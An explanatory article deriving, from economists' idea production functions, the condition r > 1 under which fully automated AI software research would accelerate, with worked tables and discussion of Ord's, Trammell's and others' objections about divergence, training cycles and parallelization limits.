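# Deriving the threshold for self-accelerating AI software progress from idea production functions

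## Background: research effort, software progress and the idea production function

In the economics of innovation, the returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times a technology doubles when the research going into it doubles. Economists have estimated r for crops, computer chips and whole national economies. People who model the future of AI now estimate it for AI software, because AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI. If they did all of it, each improvement would add to the research labor available for finding the next one, but the next one would probably be harder to find. Whether progress accelerated would depend on whether the added labor more than made up for the added difficulty.

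In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, because even with AI doing all the work, progress can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or if some other input runs short. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes: "foom" for progress that feeds on itself and speeds up, and "fizzle" for progress that slows down.

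### The quantities and how they grow

The software level, A, measures how good AI software is by how much research labor a fixed stock of computing hardware can supply when running it. If a data center runs AI systems that do the work of 1,000 researchers, and better software lets the same chips do the work of 2,000, then A has doubled.

Research effort, E, is the amount of research labor at work at a given moment, whether people or AI systems supply it. A lab with 500 researchers has E = 500 on its first day, and it still has E = 500 ten years later if nobody joins or leaves. (The 5,000 researcher-years that have piled up by then are a different quantity, cumulative research input.)

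The proportional growth rate, which is the change per year divided by the current level, is mostly what matters for both. In symbols it is (1/A)·dA/dt, where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. If A is 1,000 and rises at a rate of 100 a year, it grows at 10 percent a year. A quantity with a constant proportional growth rate has a constant doubling time, equal to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. The doubling time is about seven years at 10 percent and two years at 35 percent.

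AI software has progressed faster than either. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings, which implies a doubling time of roughly nine months and a growth rate of about 94 percent a year, compounded continuously. This calculation uses training time rather than research labor, but the arithmetic is the same.

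An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If output equals the input raised to the power 0.5, one percent more input raises output by about half a percent, so the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the input multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. In any such power function, the exponent is the elasticity, and it is the same at every level of input. Constant elasticities simplify the algebra, but real research may not have them, and Cunningham and colleagues let theirs vary.

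Under these definitions, r is the number of times software doubles with each doubling of research effort. If r = 2, software improves fourfold with each doubling of effort, and if r = 0.5, it improves by 41 percent. Because r compares two quantities that have both been growing steadily for some time, doubling a lab's research staff would not immediately make its software 2^r times as good.

### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

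Deriving r requires a rule that connects research effort to the rate of progress, which economists call an idea production function. It is based on the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. The economist Charles Jones gives the example of a spreadsheet program, which somebody has to write only once for a million workers to use it, whereas giving each of those workers a computer takes a million computers. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) concludes that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and therefore on how many people are looking for new ones.

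Paul Romer put this insight into a formal model of growth in 1990, and later received a Nobel Prize for the work. In the notation used here, the research equation of Romer's model is

dA/dt = θ·E·A

where θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is. Twice the researchers produce twice the improvement per year. The factor A stands for inherited knowledge: an engineer today gets more done than an equally trained engineer of a century ago because there are more earlier designs to draw on. Dividing both sides by A leaves a growth rate of θ·E, with no A in it. A constant research staff therefore sustains constant growth, forever. With θ = 0.0002, a staff of 100 yields 2 percent a year indefinitely, and a staff of 200 yields 4 percent.

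Jones (1995) tested the prediction that A grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, using counts of scientists and engineers doing research and development in four rich countries. The US count rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Under Romer's equation, growth of 2 percent at the start of that period should have risen to about 10 percent by the end. But the growth of US total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined, the usual proxy for A) showed no distinct trend. Japan's research staff more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while its productivity growth fell.

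Jones found that the result holds even if ideas cross borders and a single country is therefore the wrong unit to test. Research staff had risen steeply in all four countries, so any weighted sum of them would rise too. Jones concluded that the prediction is "wildly at odds with empirical evidence".

Jones's repair was to put an exponent on the last factor:

dA/dt = θ·E·A^φ, with φ (phi) below 1.

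Past discoveries may still help present research, but no longer enough for a constant number of researchers to produce constant growth. Jones developed this model in a companion paper of August 1995, "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth". According to its abstract, as given in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, research still produces the growth, but the long-run growth rate now depends only on things that economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

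Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviews an alternative to assuming φ is below 1. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others kept φ = 1 but let the variety of products grow with population, so that researchers spread out across more products. If variety grows in proportion to population, the number of researchers per product stays constant, and so does growth in each product line. Growth could then continue even with a constant population.

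Jones objects that the rival models require product variety to grow exactly as fast as population. If variety grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product line keeps rising and growth increases without limit, which is the problem these models were meant to fix. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per line falls, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. The models also require φ = 1, a specific value for how strongly old ideas help produce new ones. Still, Jones conceded in 1998 that nobody could say which class of model described the world best without estimates of the parameters. Recent models of AI progress have mostly started from Jones's version.

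### What λ, β and φ measure

The full idea production function has one more exponent, on research effort:

dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles progress, but if λ = 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its staff to double progress. Values below 1 are plausible because researchers working simultaneously can duplicate each other's work. When two teams discover the same training trick in the same month, for example, the second discovery adds nothing. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term also used in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026). The effect depends on how many people work at once, so two hundred researchers working for one year lose more to it than a hundred working for two years.

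For the remaining parameter it helps to turn the equation into one for the growth rate. Dividing both sides by A lowers the exponent on A by one, from φ to φ − 1. Writing β (beta) for 1 − φ gives

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(−β)

so φ = 1 − β, and the two forms are the same law. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, and Romer's equation is the case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

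β is how strongly proportional improvements get harder to find as the level rises. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. Think of programmers who are making a slow piece of code faster. They double its speed in the first week by removing obvious waste, and the second doubling takes a month because the obvious waste is gone. If β = 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same staff achieves only half its former growth rate.

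Authors, including Jones, switch between φ and β, and mistakes are easy to make when converting one to the other. The table shows the effect of doubling A while research effort stays the same.

| φ | β | Improvement per year (dA/dt) | Proportional growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| −2 | 3 | × 0.25 | × 0.125 |

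In the row with φ = 0.5, past discoveries make researchers more productive, so the same people add more to A each year than they used to. The growth rate still falls, because A has risen proportionally more than their output. "Researchers stand on the shoulders of giants" and "ideas are getting harder to find" are therefore compatible, provided that the second phrase refers to proportional improvements. Each discovery makes the next one harder in absolute terms only when φ is negative.

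β seems to differ widely between technologies. In the 2022 review, Jones reports a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ = 1 (the last row of the table), about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips, and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, all inferred from how much research productivity has declined. If λ = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the number of researchers needed to maintain the same growth rate by eight when β = 3, but raises it by only 15 percent when β = 0.2.

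### Steady growth and the ratio λ/β

The link between these exponents and r takes three lines of algebra. Write g_A for the proportional growth rate of software and g_E for that of research effort. The law of motion is then g_A = θ·E^λ·A^(−β). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ·ln E − β·ln A

The time derivative of a logarithm is a proportional growth rate, and θ is constant, so differentiating gives

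(growth rate of g_A) = λ·g_E − β·g_A

In steady growth, which economists call a balanced growth path, E and A each grow at a constant rate. A constant g_A has a growth rate of zero, so the left side vanishes and

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

The ratio λ/β is r. If research effort doubles over some period, software grows by r doublings over the same period. Erdil and colleagues give a rough way to estimate r from this relation, which is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research input. The relation does not include the constant θ, whose value depends on arbitrary choices such as whether to count researchers singly or in thousands.

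The second-to-last line also shows that software's growth rate tends to settle at a steady value when research effort grows at a constant rate. If software is growing faster than (λ/β)·g_E, then β·g_A is larger than λ·g_E, so the right side is negative and the growth rate falls. If software is growing more slowly than that, its growth rate rises.

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5, and research effort growing by 20 percent a year should make software grow at 1.5 × 20 = 30 percent a year. To check this against the law of motion, we can start with 100 researchers, set A to 1, and choose θ = 0.0095 so that growth begins at 30 percent.

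| Year | E | A | E^0.75 | A^0.5 | θ·E^0.75 / A^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 31.6 | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 272 | 4.48 | 66.9 | 2.12 | 30% |
| 10 | 739 | 20.1 | 141.7 | 4.48 | 30% |

The columns for E^0.75 and A^0.5 grow at the same rate, by a factor of about 4.5 over the decade, so the speedup from adding researchers cancels the slowdown from the harder search. Research effort doubles every 3.5 years and software every 2.3, so software doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort.

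If the staff stays at 739 from year 10 onward, software keeps growing at 30 percent a year forever under Romer's equation. Under Jones's, with these parameters, growth falls to 12 percent by year 20 and 7.5 percent by year 30. Software still improves without limit, and in year 20 it is about six times as good as in year 10, but its growth rate approaches zero. Under Jones's equation, lasting proportional growth therefore requires research effort to keep growing.

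That is why the theory is called "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous because it comes from people in the model choosing to do research, but only "semi" because its long-run rate is determined outside the model. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) trace the term to Jones's 1995 work and define it to mean that growth in income per person depends on some non-technological growth rate, in practice that of the population. If a government moves a larger share of its people into research, growth rises for a while and then returns to its old rate, but the level of technology stays permanently higher.

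The size and length of such a burst can be computed, and the exercise shows what r does and does not measure. Go back to the example in year 10, but this time double the staff overnight and let it continue to grow by 20 percent a year from its new size. Software growth jumps at once by a factor of 2^0.75, from 30 to about 50 percent. It then ebbs. In the 2022 review Jones gives a formula for the time until a growth rate has come halfway back to its steady value g*, having started at g_0:

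t = ln((g_0 + g*)/g_0) / (β·g*)

With these numbers it comes to 3.1 years. Software eventually reaches 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the level it would have reached without the extra staff. The immediate response to a doubling of effort thus depends on λ alone, while r governs the response after software has improved and further improvements have become harder to find.

Real economies can spend a long time away from steady growth. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950, even within semi-endogenous theory. He attributes the rest to longer schooling, better allocation of workers and resources, and a rising share of the world's people doing research. None of these changes can continue forever, but they have kept research effort growing faster than population for decades. Dividing one growth rate by another to get r can therefore mislead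 if either rate had not been steady.

### The closed loop

Throughout, research effort grows for reasons unrelated to A, either because more people are born or because more of them become researchers. In the same review, Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute for more researchers, because twenty years of schooling raise a person's productivity by some fixed factor, and the next generation gets only the same factor from its own twenty years.

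AI software could behave differently, since better software is itself more research labor. The standard way to model this is to let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If c is the amount of hardware that runs the AI researchers, then

E = c·A

This is nearly true by definition, because A measures how much research labor a unit of hardware supplies. Research effort now grows at exactly the same rate as software. Epoch AI uses this setup to show that progress speeds up without limit if r is greater than 1. A 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, as described by Ord, is a historical parallel. In that model, better technology supported more people over the last million years, and more people produced better technology. Growth accelerated there too, because technology increased its own research input.

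The most conspicuous of several assumptions behind the equation E = c·A is that research is fully automated. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, doubling A would not double research effort, and the modeler would need a further rule for how human and AI labor combine. With full automation, the modeler only has to compare the effect of more labor with the effect of harder problems. The equation describes what happens after full automation and does not predict when that will occur. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that could match human researchers at equal cost from AI that has replaced them, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job.

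The assumption of fixed hardware needs more defense, since AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can. Ord notes that if software improves itself quickly enough, hardware hardly grows in the meantime, so treating it as constant introduces little error. Epoch AI adds that the assumption is conservative. More chips would mean more AI researchers, so software progress that accelerates on fixed hardware would accelerate even more if hardware grew. Holding hardware constant also isolates the effect of software research. If c were growing, research could speed up because of the extra chips, even if the returns to software research were poor.

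In the model, A stands for efficiency, although the interesting thing about AI is surely its intelligence. As A grows, AI researchers become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but each is only as able as a human researcher. Ord calls the resulting growth a "labour explosion". Using efficiency instead of intelligence avoids the very hard problem of measuring intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because real AI systems could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was more productive.

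The setup's least conservative assumption is that labor is the only input to research. Much of the work on AI software consists of training models to test ideas, which takes computing power as well as labor. Epoch AI warns that the computing power needed for such experiments may not fall much as software improves elsewhere. In that case, a loop on fixed hardware would add AI researchers without adding experiments, and the simple model would overstate the chance of acceleration. Fixing the hardware therefore understates how many AI researchers there could be, but as long as E = c·A leaves out experiments, it also hides how little each researcher might be able to test.

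## Deriving the condition r > 1

### From two equations to one

In the closed loop, the idea production function dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β) still governs progress, but research effort no longer has a life of its own, because E = c·A. Putting c·A in the place of E gives

dA/dt = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^(1−β)

Neither θ nor c changes over time, so they merge into a single constant, k = θ·c^λ. The exponents on A add up:

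dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, g:

g = k·A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, research labor doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Further improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If λ is larger than β, the first effect outweighs the second and growth speeds up with every improvement. If λ equals β, software grows at the constant rate k, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

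For positive β, dividing both sides of λ > β by β gives λ/β > 1, which is r > 1. In the loop, each doubling of software doubles effort, so with r = 1.5, one doubling of effort leads to 1.5 more doublings of effort.

The condition r > 1 is equivalent to λ > β only when β is positive. If λ = 0.6 and β = −0.2, improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Growth then accelerates both for this reason and because better software adds to research input, yet r is −3. In such cases, the condition to use is λ > β.

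### When the equation diverges

The growth rate of g still equals λ·g_E − β·g, but in the closed loop g_E is g itself, so

(1/g)·dg/dt = (λ − β)·g

The growth rate now grows, and it does so faster the higher it already is. The solution is simplest in terms of the reciprocal, 1/g. Its derivative is −(1/g²)·dg/dt, which equals −(λ − β), a constant. So 1/g changes in a straight line from its starting value 1/g₀:

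1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ − β)·t

If λ > β, the line reaches zero at

t* = 1/((λ − β)·g₀)

and at that moment both the growth rate and A are infinite.

In the earlier example, with λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 30 percent a year, closing the loop changes the result completely, even though the research technology is the same.

| Year | Software level, effort growing 20% a year | Software level, closed loop | Growth rate, closed loop |
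|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 48% |
| 10 | 20 | 256 | 120% |
| 12 | 37 | 10,000 | 300% |
| 13 | 49 | 2.6 million | 1,200% |

Divergence comes at 1/(0.25 × 0.30), or 13.3 years. For the first five years the two paths are not very different.

Swapping the two exponents makes r = 2/3, and 1/g rises linearly instead. The growth rate g falls to 17 percent by year 10 and to 3.5 percent by year 100. Software is still about 5,000 times better by year 100 than at the start, so "fizzle" refers only to the falling growth rate.

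The same results are often easier to use as doubling times. Because g is multiplied by 2^(λ−β) whenever A doubles, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive this rule and rewrite it in terms of r. Since β = λ/r, the exponent β − λ is λ/r − λ, and the factor becomes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

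(Their version multiplies λ by the labor exponent α, which is 1 when labor is the only input to research.) In the example, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last. If the first takes D years and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − q) years, which is finite. Ord recounts a simple case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. This case is the closed loop with λ − β = 1. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and all of them together take four years.

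### A worked example with estimated exponents

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

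For growth to become ten times faster, A^0.39 has to rise tenfold, which takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements double the efficiency of training. They then round up to nine doublings and add the terms:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

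The straight-line formula gives the same answer without the rounding. Growth is ten times faster when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, and since 1/g falls steadily, that happens after nine-tenths of the time to divergence. The doubling times add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months, so growth is ten times faster at 17 months. The same model therefore predicts infinite software two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that such models break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also point out that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in the example.

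If 4.5 months is the length of the first doubling, it already includes some acceleration, and growth is ten times faster after 17 months. If it is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate (0.69/4.5, or about 15 percent a month), the first doubling takes just under four months and growth is ten times faster after 15 months.

A bigger assumption is that the loop starts at today's pace of software progress. The pace could jump when AI takes over the research, because AI researchers might greatly outnumber the people they replace. Davidson and Houlden guess that it would rise by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Since g₀ is in the denominator of t*, an eightfold jump would cut the 17 months to about two, with the tenfold rise measured from the new pace.

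### Why r does not determine the speed

The factor 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) is smaller than 1 when r is above 1, so r determines whether doubling times get shorter or longer. But two technologies with the same r can accelerate at very different speeds if they have different values of λ. The second row of the table halves both of the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, and the third row has a higher r than the first two. All three rows start with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

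| λ | β | r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time until growth is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 93% | 60 months | 10-billion-fold |

The case with the highest r accelerates most slowly, because speed depends on the difference λ − β, while r depends on the ratio λ/β. The λ of 1.40 is therefore important. It means that doubling the number of simultaneous researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. The usual assumption is that they get in each other's way more than they help. With λ = 1 and the same r, the 17 months become 23.

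As the last column suggests, if λ − β is small, software has to improve enormously before growth accelerates much, and it may reach physical limits first. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by assuming a ceiling on software, with r falling by the same amount at each doubling and reaching zero at the ceiling. From their median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. With their other median values, including 0.3 for the exponent corresponding to λ, growth peaks at roughly 15 percent above its rate when the loop began. Nearly all of the speed in that median case comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from r being above 1.

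### The condition β < 0

A much stricter condition for infinite progress in finite time, β < 0, also appears in this literature. Davidson and Houlden attribute it to a book chapter by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, one of whom is the Charles Jones associated with the idea production function.

The condition is correct if research effort, E, does not grow with software. With E constant, the growth rate θ·E^λ·A^(−β) rises with A only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. None of the technologies for which Jones reports a β meets this condition, not even computer chips.

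It is not the condition that Aghion and colleagues derive for automated research, however. In that case, which they also present in the lecture *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), machines replace all the researchers:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

Here K is the stock of machines, which the economy builds out of its output. Output rises with A, so research effort does grow with technology. Aghion and colleagues show that the equation behaves much like dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which diverges if φ is above zero. Because φ = 1 − β, the condition is β < 1. K has no exponent in their equation, so λ is 1, and β < 1 is the same condition as r > 1. Their date of divergence, 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level, agrees too, because in the simplified equation φ is λ − β and A₀^φ is the initial growth rate.

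The confusion probably comes from the exponent 1 + φ, which looks like the exponent 1 − β in the idea production function. Equating the two gives φ = −β and the condition β < 0, but the 1 in 1 + φ represents the machines, which are already included in A. The stricter reading does fit the chapter's second example, where "a unit of AI" works on improving itself and its intelligence follows dA/dt = A^(1+ω). If one unit of AI means a fixed amount of research effort, then 1 + ω equals 1 − β, and an explosion does need a negative β. Converting such a condition requires knowing whether the exponent on A already includes the growth of research effort.

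Aghion and colleagues also show how full automation could fail to produce an explosion, since AI might help researchers search for ideas without changing which ideas there are to find. In their example, researchers draw ideas at random from a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare, and the level of technology, A, is set by the best idea so far. Progress is then proportional to the number of researchers times A^(1−β), where β measures how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better. With research fully automated, progress is proportional to A^(2−β). β must be above 1 for the average idea to have a finite value, so this exponent is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises.

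The chapter distinguishes fishing-out from the burden of knowledge, which also makes human research harder because people need ever longer training to reach the frontier of a field. An AI system that could absorb far more of a field than any person might avoid this burden. A β estimated from human research would then overstate the β of the closed loop, and r would be higher after automation than before it.

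### Ord's objection to the divergence

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The models are useful if they describe a long stretch of the path before something else intervenes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that the standard derivation conflates accelerating growth with diverging growth. Aghion and colleagues make the same distinction. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date. In the equation dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β), any acceleration leads to divergence. Ord attributes this to two assumptions, the power law and continuous feedback.

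Equations that don't follow the power law can make growth accelerate without A becoming infinite at a finite date. If dA/dt = A·ln A, for example, the growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit as software improves, but A grows as an exponential of an exponential and so is finite at every date. Ord describes a case that could produce this equation, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number.

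In such a world, a one percent rise in A raises the growth rate by 1/ln A percent, so the measured λ − β would be positive at every level and r would always be above 1. But λ − β would keep shrinking toward zero. A diverges if λ − β stays above some fixed positive number forever, and no measurement over a limited range can establish that. Ord concludes more generally that returns measured over a finite stretch are some evidence about a singularity but can neither confirm nor rule one out. Even so, Ord regards equations like A·ln A as a narrow class that a little fishing-out would upset, and would treat them as a footnote if the power law were the only assumption in doubt.

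Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of divergence. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure eventually outgrows every exponential but never diverges. By the straight-line result, 1/g falls by the same amount each month in the closed loop, but in Ord's example it falls from 10 to 5 to 3.3 and flattens out.

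The assumption of continuous feedback matters more. In the differential equation, every improvement starts helping with research as soon as it is discovered, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds, as developers design, train and deploy each new model. Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists continuous growth among its simplifications. Ord shows that this simplification determines whether there is a singularity. He calls the length of one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that A diverges if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

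If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at that date, however steeply the gains rise. But if the cycles shrink quickly enough, the gains need not rise at all. If cycles last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, adding the same amount each time produces a singularity within a year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their total length is infinite.

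To see what this does to the closed loop, let the AI systems doing the research change only every T months. Effort stays at c·A_n throughout cycle n, while improvements get harder to find as usual. The idea production function then gives

A_(n+1) = A_n·(1 + β·k·T·A_n^(λ−β))^(1/β)

The following comparison of the two versions uses Chan and colleagues' exponents, the same initial growth rate (13.5 percent a month), and three-month cycles. They say a frontier training run can take about that long.

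| Month | Software level, continuous feedback | Software level, three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 5 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 19 | diverges | – |
| 24 | – | 107 |
| 36 | – | 290,000 |

Ord is right that the divergence disappears. Growth also takes considerably longer to become ten times faster, about three years instead of 17 months. But it still accelerates. Software improves by 40 percent in the first cycle and 18-fold in the twelfth, and the improvement per cycle keeps rising.

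With discrete cycles, r > 1 is still the condition for acceleration, but it no longer makes software infinite at a definite date. The factor by which software improves in a cycle contains A_n^(λ−β), so it rises with the software level A_n only if λ > β, as in the continuous case. Once A_n is large, each cycle roughly raises it to the power r = λ/β, which multiplies its logarithm by about r.

Ord sketches a milder explosion, in which growth accelerates while generation times fall toward machine speeds, continues at a fast but constant exponential rate once they can fall no further, and finally levels off. The middle phase requires each cycle to improve software by the same proportion, which in the closed loop is the special case λ = β. If λ > β, growth keeps accelerating after the cycles stop getting shorter.

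### Shorter cycles and larger teams

Developers could also use some of their software improvements to shorten the training cycle. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the pace would otherwise double after 1/0.39, or about 2.6, doublings of software, so it now takes 3.6. In effect, λ − β falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the 17 months become about 23. The reduced value is positive whenever λ − β is positive, so this kind of retraining slows the acceleration without reversing it.

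A rougher calculation in Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives longer delays. In this calculation, an explosion takes about three times as long with retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Forethought describes the note's methods as tentative.

These points restore the singularity only if cycle times can shrink toward zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely. An AI agent might take only seconds to redesign the program that coordinates its work, but that loop improves only a tiny part of what makes AI research better, and its gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

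Finally, the term E^λ allows for duplicated work, but it also assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. The available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise this limit, but perhaps not as fast as better software increases the number of researchers.

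In Trammell's model, r < 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but r > 1 no longer guarantees one. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, r > 1 still leads to an explosion. If the limit rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation may produce faster exponential growth that does not accelerate indefinitely.

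The closed loop gives a rough idea of how fast the limit would have to rise for growth to accelerate. Suppose the largest useful research effort grows as A^q, with q below 1. Once the limit binds, the growth rate is proportional to A^(qλ−β), which rises only if q·r > 1. With r = 1.39, q must exceed 0.72, so a 10 percent improvement in software would have to come with at least a 7 percent increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast this limit rises, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping.

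## Choosing between cumulative and per-period research input

If a lab doubles its research staff overnight, its software level rises only as the extra work accumulates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input, N, doubles. Epoch AI instead uses the ratio λ/β from the idea production function, whose input is research effort at a given instant.

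The two definitions give the same number if research effort has grown steadily for a long time. Otherwise they can differ by a factor of two, and if λ is not 1, the cumulative definition does not give a unique number.

### Counting all earlier work

Eth and Davidson illustrate their definition with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and enough papers double the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of hardware can run. In their example of a fizzle, three doublings of software take 2, 6 and 18 papers. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, these doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In their example of an explosion, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5 papers and so on), so the doublings get shorter.

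To calculate r from these numbers, we need the total number of papers ever written, because Eth and Davidson specify that cumulative input includes all earlier work in the field. Suppose one paper already existed at the start of the fizzle. The total then goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, tripling each time software doubles. Tripling equals log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 doublings, so r is 1/1.58, or 0.63. The numbers in the explosion fit an initial stock of four papers, which grows to 6, 9 and 13.5. The total grows 1.5-fold each time software doubles, so r is 1/log₂(1.5), or 1.71.

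An analyst who overlooked the one early paper in the fizzle would count cumulative totals of 2, 8 and 26. Software doubles once in each step, while input doubles twice in the first step and 1.7 times in the second. The analyst would conclude that r had risen from 0.50 to 0.59, although nothing about the research had changed.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect a fixed number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative work. Because of fishing-out, a constant stream of ideas takes more and more work to sustain. Each idea improves software by some proportion, so a constant stream of them produces exponential growth. Many manufactured goods also follow experience curves, in which the cost per item falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number made. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades.

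Eth and Davidson point out that experience curves concern production rather than research. It is also hard to use them to distinguish cumulative from current input. When a quantity grows exponentially, its running total grows at the same rate, so a technology that improves in step with one also improves in step with the other. Eth and Davidson regard their formulation as one of the likelier places for a mistaken assumption to overturn their analysis.

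### Integrating the law of motion

The idea production function contains only current effort, but cumulative input appears when we integrate it. Multiplying both sides of dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β) by A^(β−1) moves every A to the left:

A^(β−1)·dA/dt = θ·E^λ

By the chain rule, the left side is the time derivative of A^β/β. Integrating from a starting date at which the software level is A₀ gives

A^β = A₀^β + β·θ·∫E^λ dt

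Tadepalli (2026) derives the same equation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and describes the integral as cumulative research "net of duplication". The integral adds up research effort over time, after the exponent λ discounts work done in parallel.

If λ = 1, there is no discount, and the integral is the number of researcher-years since the starting date. The starting level converts into researcher-years as well, because A₀^β/(β·θ) is the amount of research that the law requires to reach A₀ from zero. If N includes this earlier research, the equation becomes

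A = (β·θ·N)^(1/β)

Each doubling of cumulative research input N multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so r is exactly 1/β. This holds whether N doubled because the field hired more researchers or because the existing researchers kept working for longer.

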